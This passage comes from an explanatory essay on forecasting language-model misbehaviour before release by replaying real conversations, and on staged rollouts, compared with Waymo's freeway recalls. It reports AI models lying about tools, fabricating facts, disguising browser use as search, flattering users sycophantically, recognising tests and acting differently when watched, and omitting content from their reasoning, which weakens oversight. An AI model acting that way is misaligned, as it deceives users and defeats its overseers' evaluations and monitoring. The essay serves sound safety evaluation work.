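2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
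4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze a way of measuring each one. Here, this means a fixed set of instructions for another model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The candidate adds only one reply to the conversation, which may already contain many exchanges. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

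Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software had already removed identifying details. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the main results may not apply to those uses.

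The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from serious harms such as helping with violent crime to much milder problems such as asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing a task.

The most rigorous test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so those results could not have influenced the new forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

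### Forecasts compared with real use

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used in launch decisions, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered the same nine categories across three model changes, giving 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were changes in extremist content. No model had produced any in that test, so it could not detect a difference between them.

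The simulation's advantage was limited to large changes. In the other 14 comparisons, it was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 test. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would come out as 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger, as these examples from the GPT-5.4 test show:

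| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. But they forecast about 17,000 cases per billion replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was about 352,000, or 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, whereas it actually became three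 times as common.

A much simpler forecast is that every misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). This p-value means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two-thirds of the time.

The average depends mostly on three common misbehaviours, because the researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation's success in predicting lies about tools almost exactly offset its error on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

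The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't fully exploit this, because nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

The first analysis of the April forecasts was more favourable to the simulation because of two errors. A transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The researchers also miscalculated the rates from Challenging Prompts. After they corrected these, the simulation's rate forecasts were better in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8. They corrected both errors after seeing the real results, so they do not treat the remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

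### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people write different things to the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having the model replay its own real conversations. Since the prompts were the ones people had actually sent to GPT-5.4, any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, had to come from the replay environment, such as the software that generated the replies or the results that tools returned. They then isolated the effect of the prompts by comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, using the same environment for both.

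The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the environment multiply with errors from other sources, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the version that serves users, which they say they have since fixed.

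Developers can look for this kind of error before release by having the current model replay its own conversations. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 38 per 100,000 in the simulation but 56 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have changed it from 37 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63. But for sexual content, the correction would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

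The prompts had a smaller effect, but they do change over time. In many categories, the misbehaviour rate varied more over the weeks a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the models' standing instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

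### Models that recognise a test

Realistic prompts also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

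| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. In every group of traditional tests, including ordinary coding and maths problems, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

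In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations. In an actual forecast, the candidate model reads earlier replies by a different model and might notice that they are not its own. The results also cannot show whether a more capable model would recognise a replay.

Recent models often suspect that they are in a traditional test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models are becoming harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That leaves so few other runs that it is very difficult to learn from such a test how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

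A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's written reasoning, as Williams and colleagues did for two of their measures, can therefore miss many cases in which the model recognises a test.

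A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic study that examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words. The study linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

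Other experiments have found effects in both directions. In one test environment that made cheating tempting, the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes these results as very tentative.

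Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A developer therefore cannot correct a test result by assuming that models always behave better when they are aware of being observed.

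### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder for an agent that uses tools. A coding agent may read files, edit them and contact other services hundreds of times during a task, and each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. It may be impossible to recreate all those systems as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast, such as leaking private data.

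Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could return the same result for the same action and imitate the original failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run many commands for real
- a database of past tool calls and their results
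- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, using only tasks for which they had the complete code. A GPT-5.4 judge was given the original run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

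This is strong evidence that the runs look realistic to a judge as capable as GPT-5.4, though a better judge might notice differences it missed. Realistic-looking runs can also give the wrong failure rate. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks, and it misbehaved at close to the real rates. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report a comparison with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

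The record of the original task is less useful when the new model takes a different approach. If the new model deletes a folder that the earlier model never touched, the simulator has to predict the consequences from the other aids. New kinds of failure may be especially likely to involve actions that the earlier model didn't take.

### Comparison with recorded drives

Developers of driverless cars face a similar problem when they replay recorded drives. They can feed the sensor data from an old drive into new software and see what it would have done. They can also run the new software, without giving it control, in a car that a person or an older system is driving, which is often called shadow mode. In both cases, the new software's decisions have no effect on the traffic. If it would have braked two seconds earlier, the sensor data still come from a car that kept going, and the driver behind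 never reacts to the earlier braking.

The rest of a recorded conversation also stops being valid once the new model gives a different reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old one. Deployment Simulation avoids this by stopping after one reply. One reply is enough to detect some harms, such as giving instructions for a weapon, because the reply itself is the failure. In driving, however, whether one bad decision leads to a crash depends on what the car and everyone around it do next.

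Harm that develops gradually is harder to forecast from one reply. For example, a new model might slowly encourage users to depend on it emotionally. In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the new model's gradual influence is missing. The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, although problems with the replay environment could also explain this.

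A coding agent is more like a self-driving car, since each action changes the situation it faces next. The simulated tools serve the same purpose as simulated traffic, and unrealistic responses from them can distort the estimated failure rate in the same way.

A developer could also imitate shadow mode by having the candidate answer live conversations without showing its replies to anyone. This would keep the prompts up to date, but users would still be reacting to the old model. The developer has to release the new model to at least some users to learn how they respond to it.

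### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. Its creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team had three GPT-5-series models each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

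Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. An error of 2.44 times would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into about 24 or 4. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They could help an outsider notice a large problem, but they are too inaccurate to settle a close comparison between models.

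Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some categories of failure are judged partly on that reasoning. For example, OpenAI says a model fabricates a fact when it presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. In the categories where the grader normally reads the reasoning, the average error with WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader could see only the reply, but this difference could be due to chance.

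In a companion post about WildChat, OpenAI warns that people now use AI very differently, so the old conversations may not provoke the same failures. The data may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because all the conversations were with ChatGPT's models. An auditor could still run models from several companies on the same conversations, which is difficult with private data.

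### Failures that a replay can miss

A forecast can match the later results and still be wrong about the harm, because the same grader is used for both. If a grader detects only about half of a model's lies, both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as predicted. If it never detects a particular kind of deception, it will report zero both times. Checking forecasts after release therefore does not replace checking the grader, for example by having experts review a sample of replies.

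Detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's warning, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

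Rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

An audit can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at even higher rates. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release and found no new kind. They had assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the result rules out only misbehaviour more frequent than about one in 35,000 replies, a rate that would produce more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies. There is little evidence that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times, because calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour known to have appeared in these releases, was fairly common.

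For rarer failures, the researchers suggest a form of importance sampling. Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities could also help, but both approaches need conversations that resemble the dangerous ones.

Old conversations also lack requests that only the new model can carry out, such as sending an email. Williams and colleagues found that changes in the prompts had only a modest effect between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they warn against expecting the same when a model's capabilities suddenly expand.

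## Staged rollouts and how much each stage justifies

A staged rollout can show a developer how people respond to a new model and use its new abilities, which replaying old conversations cannot. It starts with a small amount of use and expands only if the record so far is good enough.

Suppose a model has a fault that causes one failure in 10 million conversations. If the developer releases it for a billion conversations and reviews the record only at the end, there will be about 100 failures. If the developer also reviews the record after 1 million, 10 million and 100 million conversations, and withdraws the model at the first review that finds a failure, there will be about four on average. At least one failure is still almost certain, but the stages reduce how many more happen before the developer reacts, as long as the developer recognises the failure and can withdraw the model.

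### The confidence horizon

A stage without failures is also evidence about the next one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to calculate how much further use that evidence supports. They estimate the probability of no failure over a given amount of future use, because the decision to expand depends more directly on this probability than on a failure rate. The confidence horizon is the amount of further use for which the probability stays above a chosen level, such as 95%.

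Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference that needs only one prior belief. This is P, the probability that the system has no relevant fault, meaning that its failure rate is zero for the harm in question. The planned future use is k times the past exposure. If the system does have a fault, s is the probability that it would have got through the past exposure without failing. It would then get through the past and the future together with probability s^(k+1). After a clean record, Bayes' theorem gives

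probability of no future failure = [P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × s]

The denominator is the probability that the record is clean so far, and the numerator is the probability that it is clean so far and stays clean. Nobody knows s, so the guaranteed probability is the formula's lowest value over all s between 0 and 1.

If s is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and the clean record practically rules it out. If s is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it is unlikely to matter soon. The worst case lies in between. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, it is at s = 0.69:

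[0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69^6] / [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69] = 0.911 / 0.969 = 0.94

A system with this fault has a 69% chance of passing the first stage. If it passes, it has a 16% chance of completing five times as much further use without failing.

| Future use as a multiple of past use (k) | P = 50% | P = 90% | P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 65% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
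| 100 | 52% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

The guaranteed probability is never lower than P, because a system without the fault will never fail. A clean record raises this probability, but by less as the planned use grows. With P at 90%, the record cuts the risk of a failure from 10% to 2.6% if future use equals past use, but only to 9.5% if future use is 100 times as large.

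Small steps need much less prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who wants 95% confidence that further use equal to 4% of the record will be free of failures needs a prior confidence P of only 7%.

A single failure proves that the failure rate is not zero, so all the confidence disappears. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in the early stages, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming for a car meant to travel 100 million km between such accidents. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, so the method no longer applies.

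### When a failure rate of zero is not credible

A zero failure rate may be plausible for simple machinery, such as a monitor that stops a mining truck when an obstacle is ahead, but not for a car in city traffic. For cases like the car, Bishop and colleagues replace zero with a rate so low that it adds negligible risk over the period in question.

In one example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence that the test fleet will have none. This gives k = 3. One car drives 10,000 km in the first month without an accident, which justifies three cars for the second month, and the fleet grows to nine in the third. After the third month, the total is 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 months of driving for nine cars.

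Treating the car's failure rate as zero is a reasonable approximation for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million km. Over that distance, a car that only just meets the assumed rate has a 1% chance of an accident. Over 100 million km, it would have a 63% chance, so the approximation would be badly wrong.

### How growth shortens the horizon

The confidence horizon is an amount of use, and a growing fleet gets through it faster. With k = 5, a clean year supports five more years if the number of vehicles stays the same. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. After t clean years, the horizon h ends when total use has reached six times its present level:

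(t + h)² = 6 × t², and therefore h = (√6 − 1) × t ≈ 1.45 × t

One year without failures then supports about 17 more months of operation. If production suddenly quadruples after five years without failures, Bishop and colleagues find that the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

The change can be even sharper at the end of a pilot. Five vehicles running for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which support another 600. That is enough for ten more years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

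Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If use doubles at regular intervals, the total to date does too, and it reaches six times its present level after about 2.6 doublings. The horizon therefore stays the same as the clean record grows. If use doubles every four months, the horizon is always about ten months.

### From a million conversations to a billion

Suppose a language model has completed 1 million trial conversations without a failure, and the developer plans a billion more, so k is 1,000. If P is 90%, the trial raises the guaranteed probability of no failure by only 0.1 percentage points, to 90.1%. If P is 50%, the gain is 0.2 points, so in both cases the result depends almost entirely on what the developer believed before the trial.

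The developer could expand in smaller steps, each five times the total so far. The total would go from 1 million conversations to 6 million, 36 million, 216 million and finally 1.3 billion. With P at 90%, each step has at least a 94% chance of having no failures if the earlier steps had none. But the guaranteed chance of no failures across the whole sequence is still only about 90%, because a rare fault that doesn't show up in one step may show up in a later one. The smaller steps let the developer stop after a failure at 6 million conversations, when fewer people have been exposed.

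The value of P is hard to defend. A language model gives almost every possible output a nonzero probability, so a failure rate of exactly zero is not credible for most harms that consist of words. The developer would have to argue for a very low rate instead. To keep its contribution to the risk under 1% over a billion conversations, the rate must be below one in 100 billion. No test described so far can confirm such a rate for a frontier model.

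The model also assumes that past and future use involve the same mix of situations and that the system does not change. Bishop and colleagues warn that a summer trial is not a fair sample of winter conditions, and that one test vehicle cannot cover all the regions where a future fleet will drive. They also found that the method still helps with updates if the developer can show that each change does not reduce safety. Waymo's expansion onto freeways called both assumptions into question.

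### Waymo's stages and criteria

Waymo usually begins in a new place with a specialist in the car, moves on to driverless trips for employees, and then admits the public. It announced driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). By then, it had driven millions of freeway miles with a specialist present. It opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), people who had opted in to new features got these trips first.

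Waymo follows a similar order in new cities. Waymo (2025) says it compares the software's driving in each city with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local conditions and adjusts the software if necessary. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced that driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would initially be for employees only. In Dallas, Waymo served nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list before opening to everyone, and it described driverless freeway testing there as the last step before offering freeway routes to the public.

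The decision to move to the next stage depends on more than a single number. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how engineers and safety specialists use all the available evidence to judge whether a change would create an unreasonable risk. If they cannot establish readiness, the company delays the step. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out approval guidelines for deployment, and Waymo now uses twelve criteria. For opening freeway rides to the public, Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, along with testing and operational preparation. It doesn't specify how many of those miles had to be free of incidents, or which incidents counted.

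California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars commercially. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure exclude only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. A driver at the human benchmark that Waymo uses for city streets would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The mileage can reveal a car that is much worse than a human driver, but any stronger claim about safety has to rest on the structured safety argument that the rules also require.

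### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The freeway service began to show a recurring fault within six months of opening to the public. Waymo's two recall filings to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, list these events:

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had made operational changes |
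| May 18 | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway restrictions, then a recall with a software update |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight | An interim software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three | California's ban, a national pause and a second freeway recall |

The first filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs marking the entry ramps as closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

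Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the May events and restricted freeway driving. On June 8, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall's software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on June 16 and began to resume freeway operations on June 25.

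The autumn entries happened after these changes. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo installed an interim update that day. The update was intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second freeway filing, quoted in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

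California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, but its cars continued to drive on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

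On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for it, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

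Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events and no car hit anything. By that account, there were no failures if a failure means an injury, and a rule that stopped the service only after an injury would have let it continue. But the filings list 24 cases in seven months of cars driving into a closed lane. The DMV counted these as failures and acted on them because construction workers were present in some of the zones.

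The events also show how hard it is to confirm a repair. There were eight entries in the 37 days to November 6, or about one every four and a half days. If the entries were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would have needed two weeks without an entry for 95% confidence that the interim update had reduced the rate at all, and more than four months for the same confidence in a tenfold reduction. Three entries on the third day showed that the update had not fixed the problem.

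NHTSA is examining whether another Waymo repair worked. In late 2025, the company updated its software to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

### What city miles had shown about freeways

By the time of the ban, Waymo had reported more than 270 million driverless miles and far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those miles are good evidence of how the cars respond to other vehicles and pedestrians on city streets, and some of that skill carries over to faster roads. They are much weaker evidence of how the cars respond to ramp closure signs and long lines of cones beside freeway-speed traffic. The software had also given too much weight to other freeway hazards, and a fault like that could stay hidden however many miles the cars drove in cities.

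Freeway miles with employees and guests were more relevant, but the number of miles may be the wrong measure of exposure. Suppose one freeway trip in 2,000 passes a closure that the car could enter by mistake, and the software makes that mistake one time in 50. In 10,000 trips, the cars would pass only about five such closures and would have a 90% chance of entering none. In a public service with 10,000 freeway trips a day, a car would enter one every ten days on average. Before opening the service, the company would need to count the closures its cars pass, and perhaps set up many more on a test track.

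The mix of trips may also have changed. Waymo offered freeway rides to the public 24 hours a day, and road crews often close lanes at night. If employees travelled mostly in the daytime, they would have encountered fewer active closures than the public did over the same number of trips.

For the confidence horizon, moving onto freeways starts a new record with its own P. The city miles can help justify that P, but an assessor cannot count them as past freeway exposure. On this view, Waymo's use of separate freeway stages was sound. Its decision to expand again so quickly after the June repair was less sound, because the repaired software had probably handled few closures by then.

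### How developers stage the release of a language model

A new language model typically goes first to the developer's own employees, sometimes to selected outside organisations, then to a small share of users, and finally to everyone. Each group uses the model differently, so seeing no failures in one group may be only weak evidence of how reliable the model will be in the next.

Employees can report strange behaviour quickly and in detail. But most of their work may be programming and research, which leaves out much of what the public asks for, such as advice during a personal crisis. Internal use also carries its own risk, because an agent with access to a company's code and passwords can do serious damage before any customer has used it.

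Limited access can give defenders time to prepare, as well as provide evidence about risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that build or protect important software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities became widespread. This could reduce the harm from a later release even if the model stayed the same. However, a clean record from these organisations would be weak evidence about misuse, because they have little reason to attack anyone.

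In a small-share test, the developer gives the new model to a random share of users, such as 1%, and compares their conversations with everyone else's. Random selection makes the group representative of current users, unlike employees or invited organisations. For a product with a billion conversations a week, a one-week test yields 10 million conversations, enough to rule out failure rates above about one in 3 million if the developer can recognise every failure. The next week, at full use, would have 100 times as many conversations. With P at 90%, the guaranteed probability of no failures that week is 90.5%.

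If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back to the previous model, as long as that model is still available and computers are ready to run it. Rolling back is much easier for a chatbot than for most physical products, and this option makes it more worthwhile to expand in small steps. But a rollback can only begin once someone has noticed the harm.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

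In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

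The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the trial's measure of success rose with the harmful behaviour. A larger trial would probably have made the mistake worse, because it would have estimated more precisely how much people liked the update and so given what looked like stronger grounds for releasing it. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward weakened the influence of the signal that had held sycophancy in check.

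Recording no cases of sycophancy was little evidence of its absence, because nobody was measuring it. The expert testers saw far fewer conversations than the user trial covered, but their unease was a better warning because they were judging the behaviour itself. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the numerical results were good.

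### Rules for stopping

A developer that decides what counts as a bad result only after seeing the data can usually find a reason to continue. A stopping rule must specify in advance which events count, how many of them will halt the expansion, how long each stage must last and who has the authority to stop the rollout.

For a catastrophic harm, one event should be enough. For a milder harm, the threshold should allow for chance. Suppose a developer is willing to accept two insulting replies per million conversations, and runs a stage of a million conversations that will stop at the sixth such reply:

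| True rate per million conversations | Chance that the rule stops the stage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 93% |

The rule rarely stops an acceptable model and usually catches one five times worse than the limit. It misses most models that are only twice as bad, which take a longer stage to detect reliably. Because the failure count can only go up, the developer can check it every day without raising the chance of a false alarm.

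There should also be a rule for starting again after a repair. A repair changes the system, so the old record may no longer apply. If the repair targets a known failure, the most useful evidence is how many times the repaired system has met the conditions that caused the failure without failing again. For Waymo, that would be the number of closed lanes its repaired cars had passed without entering.

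Someone outside the company may also need the power to stop a rollout. California's April rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather. The November order restricted only freeways, which stopped the dangerous part of the service without shutting down the rest. A regulator that can only approve or ban an entire product may hesitate to act on early evidence.

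### Delayed harms and unusual early users

Some harms take longer to appear than a stage lasts. A chatbot might gradually make a lonely user dependent on it, or a coding agent might write a security flaw that attackers find a year later. If a harm takes at least a month to appear, a two-week stage will record no cases of it, however many users take part.

Rapid growth makes it easier to underestimate harms that take time to appear. Suppose the number of people who have used a model doubles every week, and a harm appears four weeks after a person starts. At any moment, only one-sixteenth of them have been using it long enough for the harm to appear. A developer that divides the number of harmed users by the total will underestimate the risk 16-fold. It can avoid this by counting only people who started at least four weeks ago, or by observing an early group for four weeks before expanding.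 Neither approach works if the developer doesn't know how long the delay is, or loses contact with the people affected.

Early users may also differ from later ones. People who opt in to new features are likely to be more enthusiastic and technically skilled than average, and better at noticing when a model is wrong. Suppose a harm affects only people in a severe mental-health crisis, who make up one in 1,000 later users but one in 10,000 early ones. The early failure rate will be a tenth of the later rate. The effect is smaller for driverless taxis because passengers don't drive, but early riders still influence where and when the cars travel.

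Testing the model on a small random share of users partly solves this problem, since those users resemble the current public. But the test cannot include people who join later because of the new model, or attackers who become interested only once the model is available everywhere.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI planned an opt-in trial phase for some users before launch. Volunteers could give more detailed comments than randomly chosen users, but they will not be typical, so the two kinds of trial work best together.

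### Releases that cannot be undone

The case for expanding in stages depends on the developer being able to stop. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can remove the file from its own website but not from other people's computers. It cannot repair those copies or limit how many people use them, and it may never learn what happened. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In effect, no later stages follow the public release, so the developer has to decide whether to publish using the evidence available beforehand.

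Offering the model through the developer's own service first would provide some evidence, but only about the original model under the developer's monitoring and filters. Even a billion clean conversations would not count as past exposure for the risk of what people might do with altered copies.

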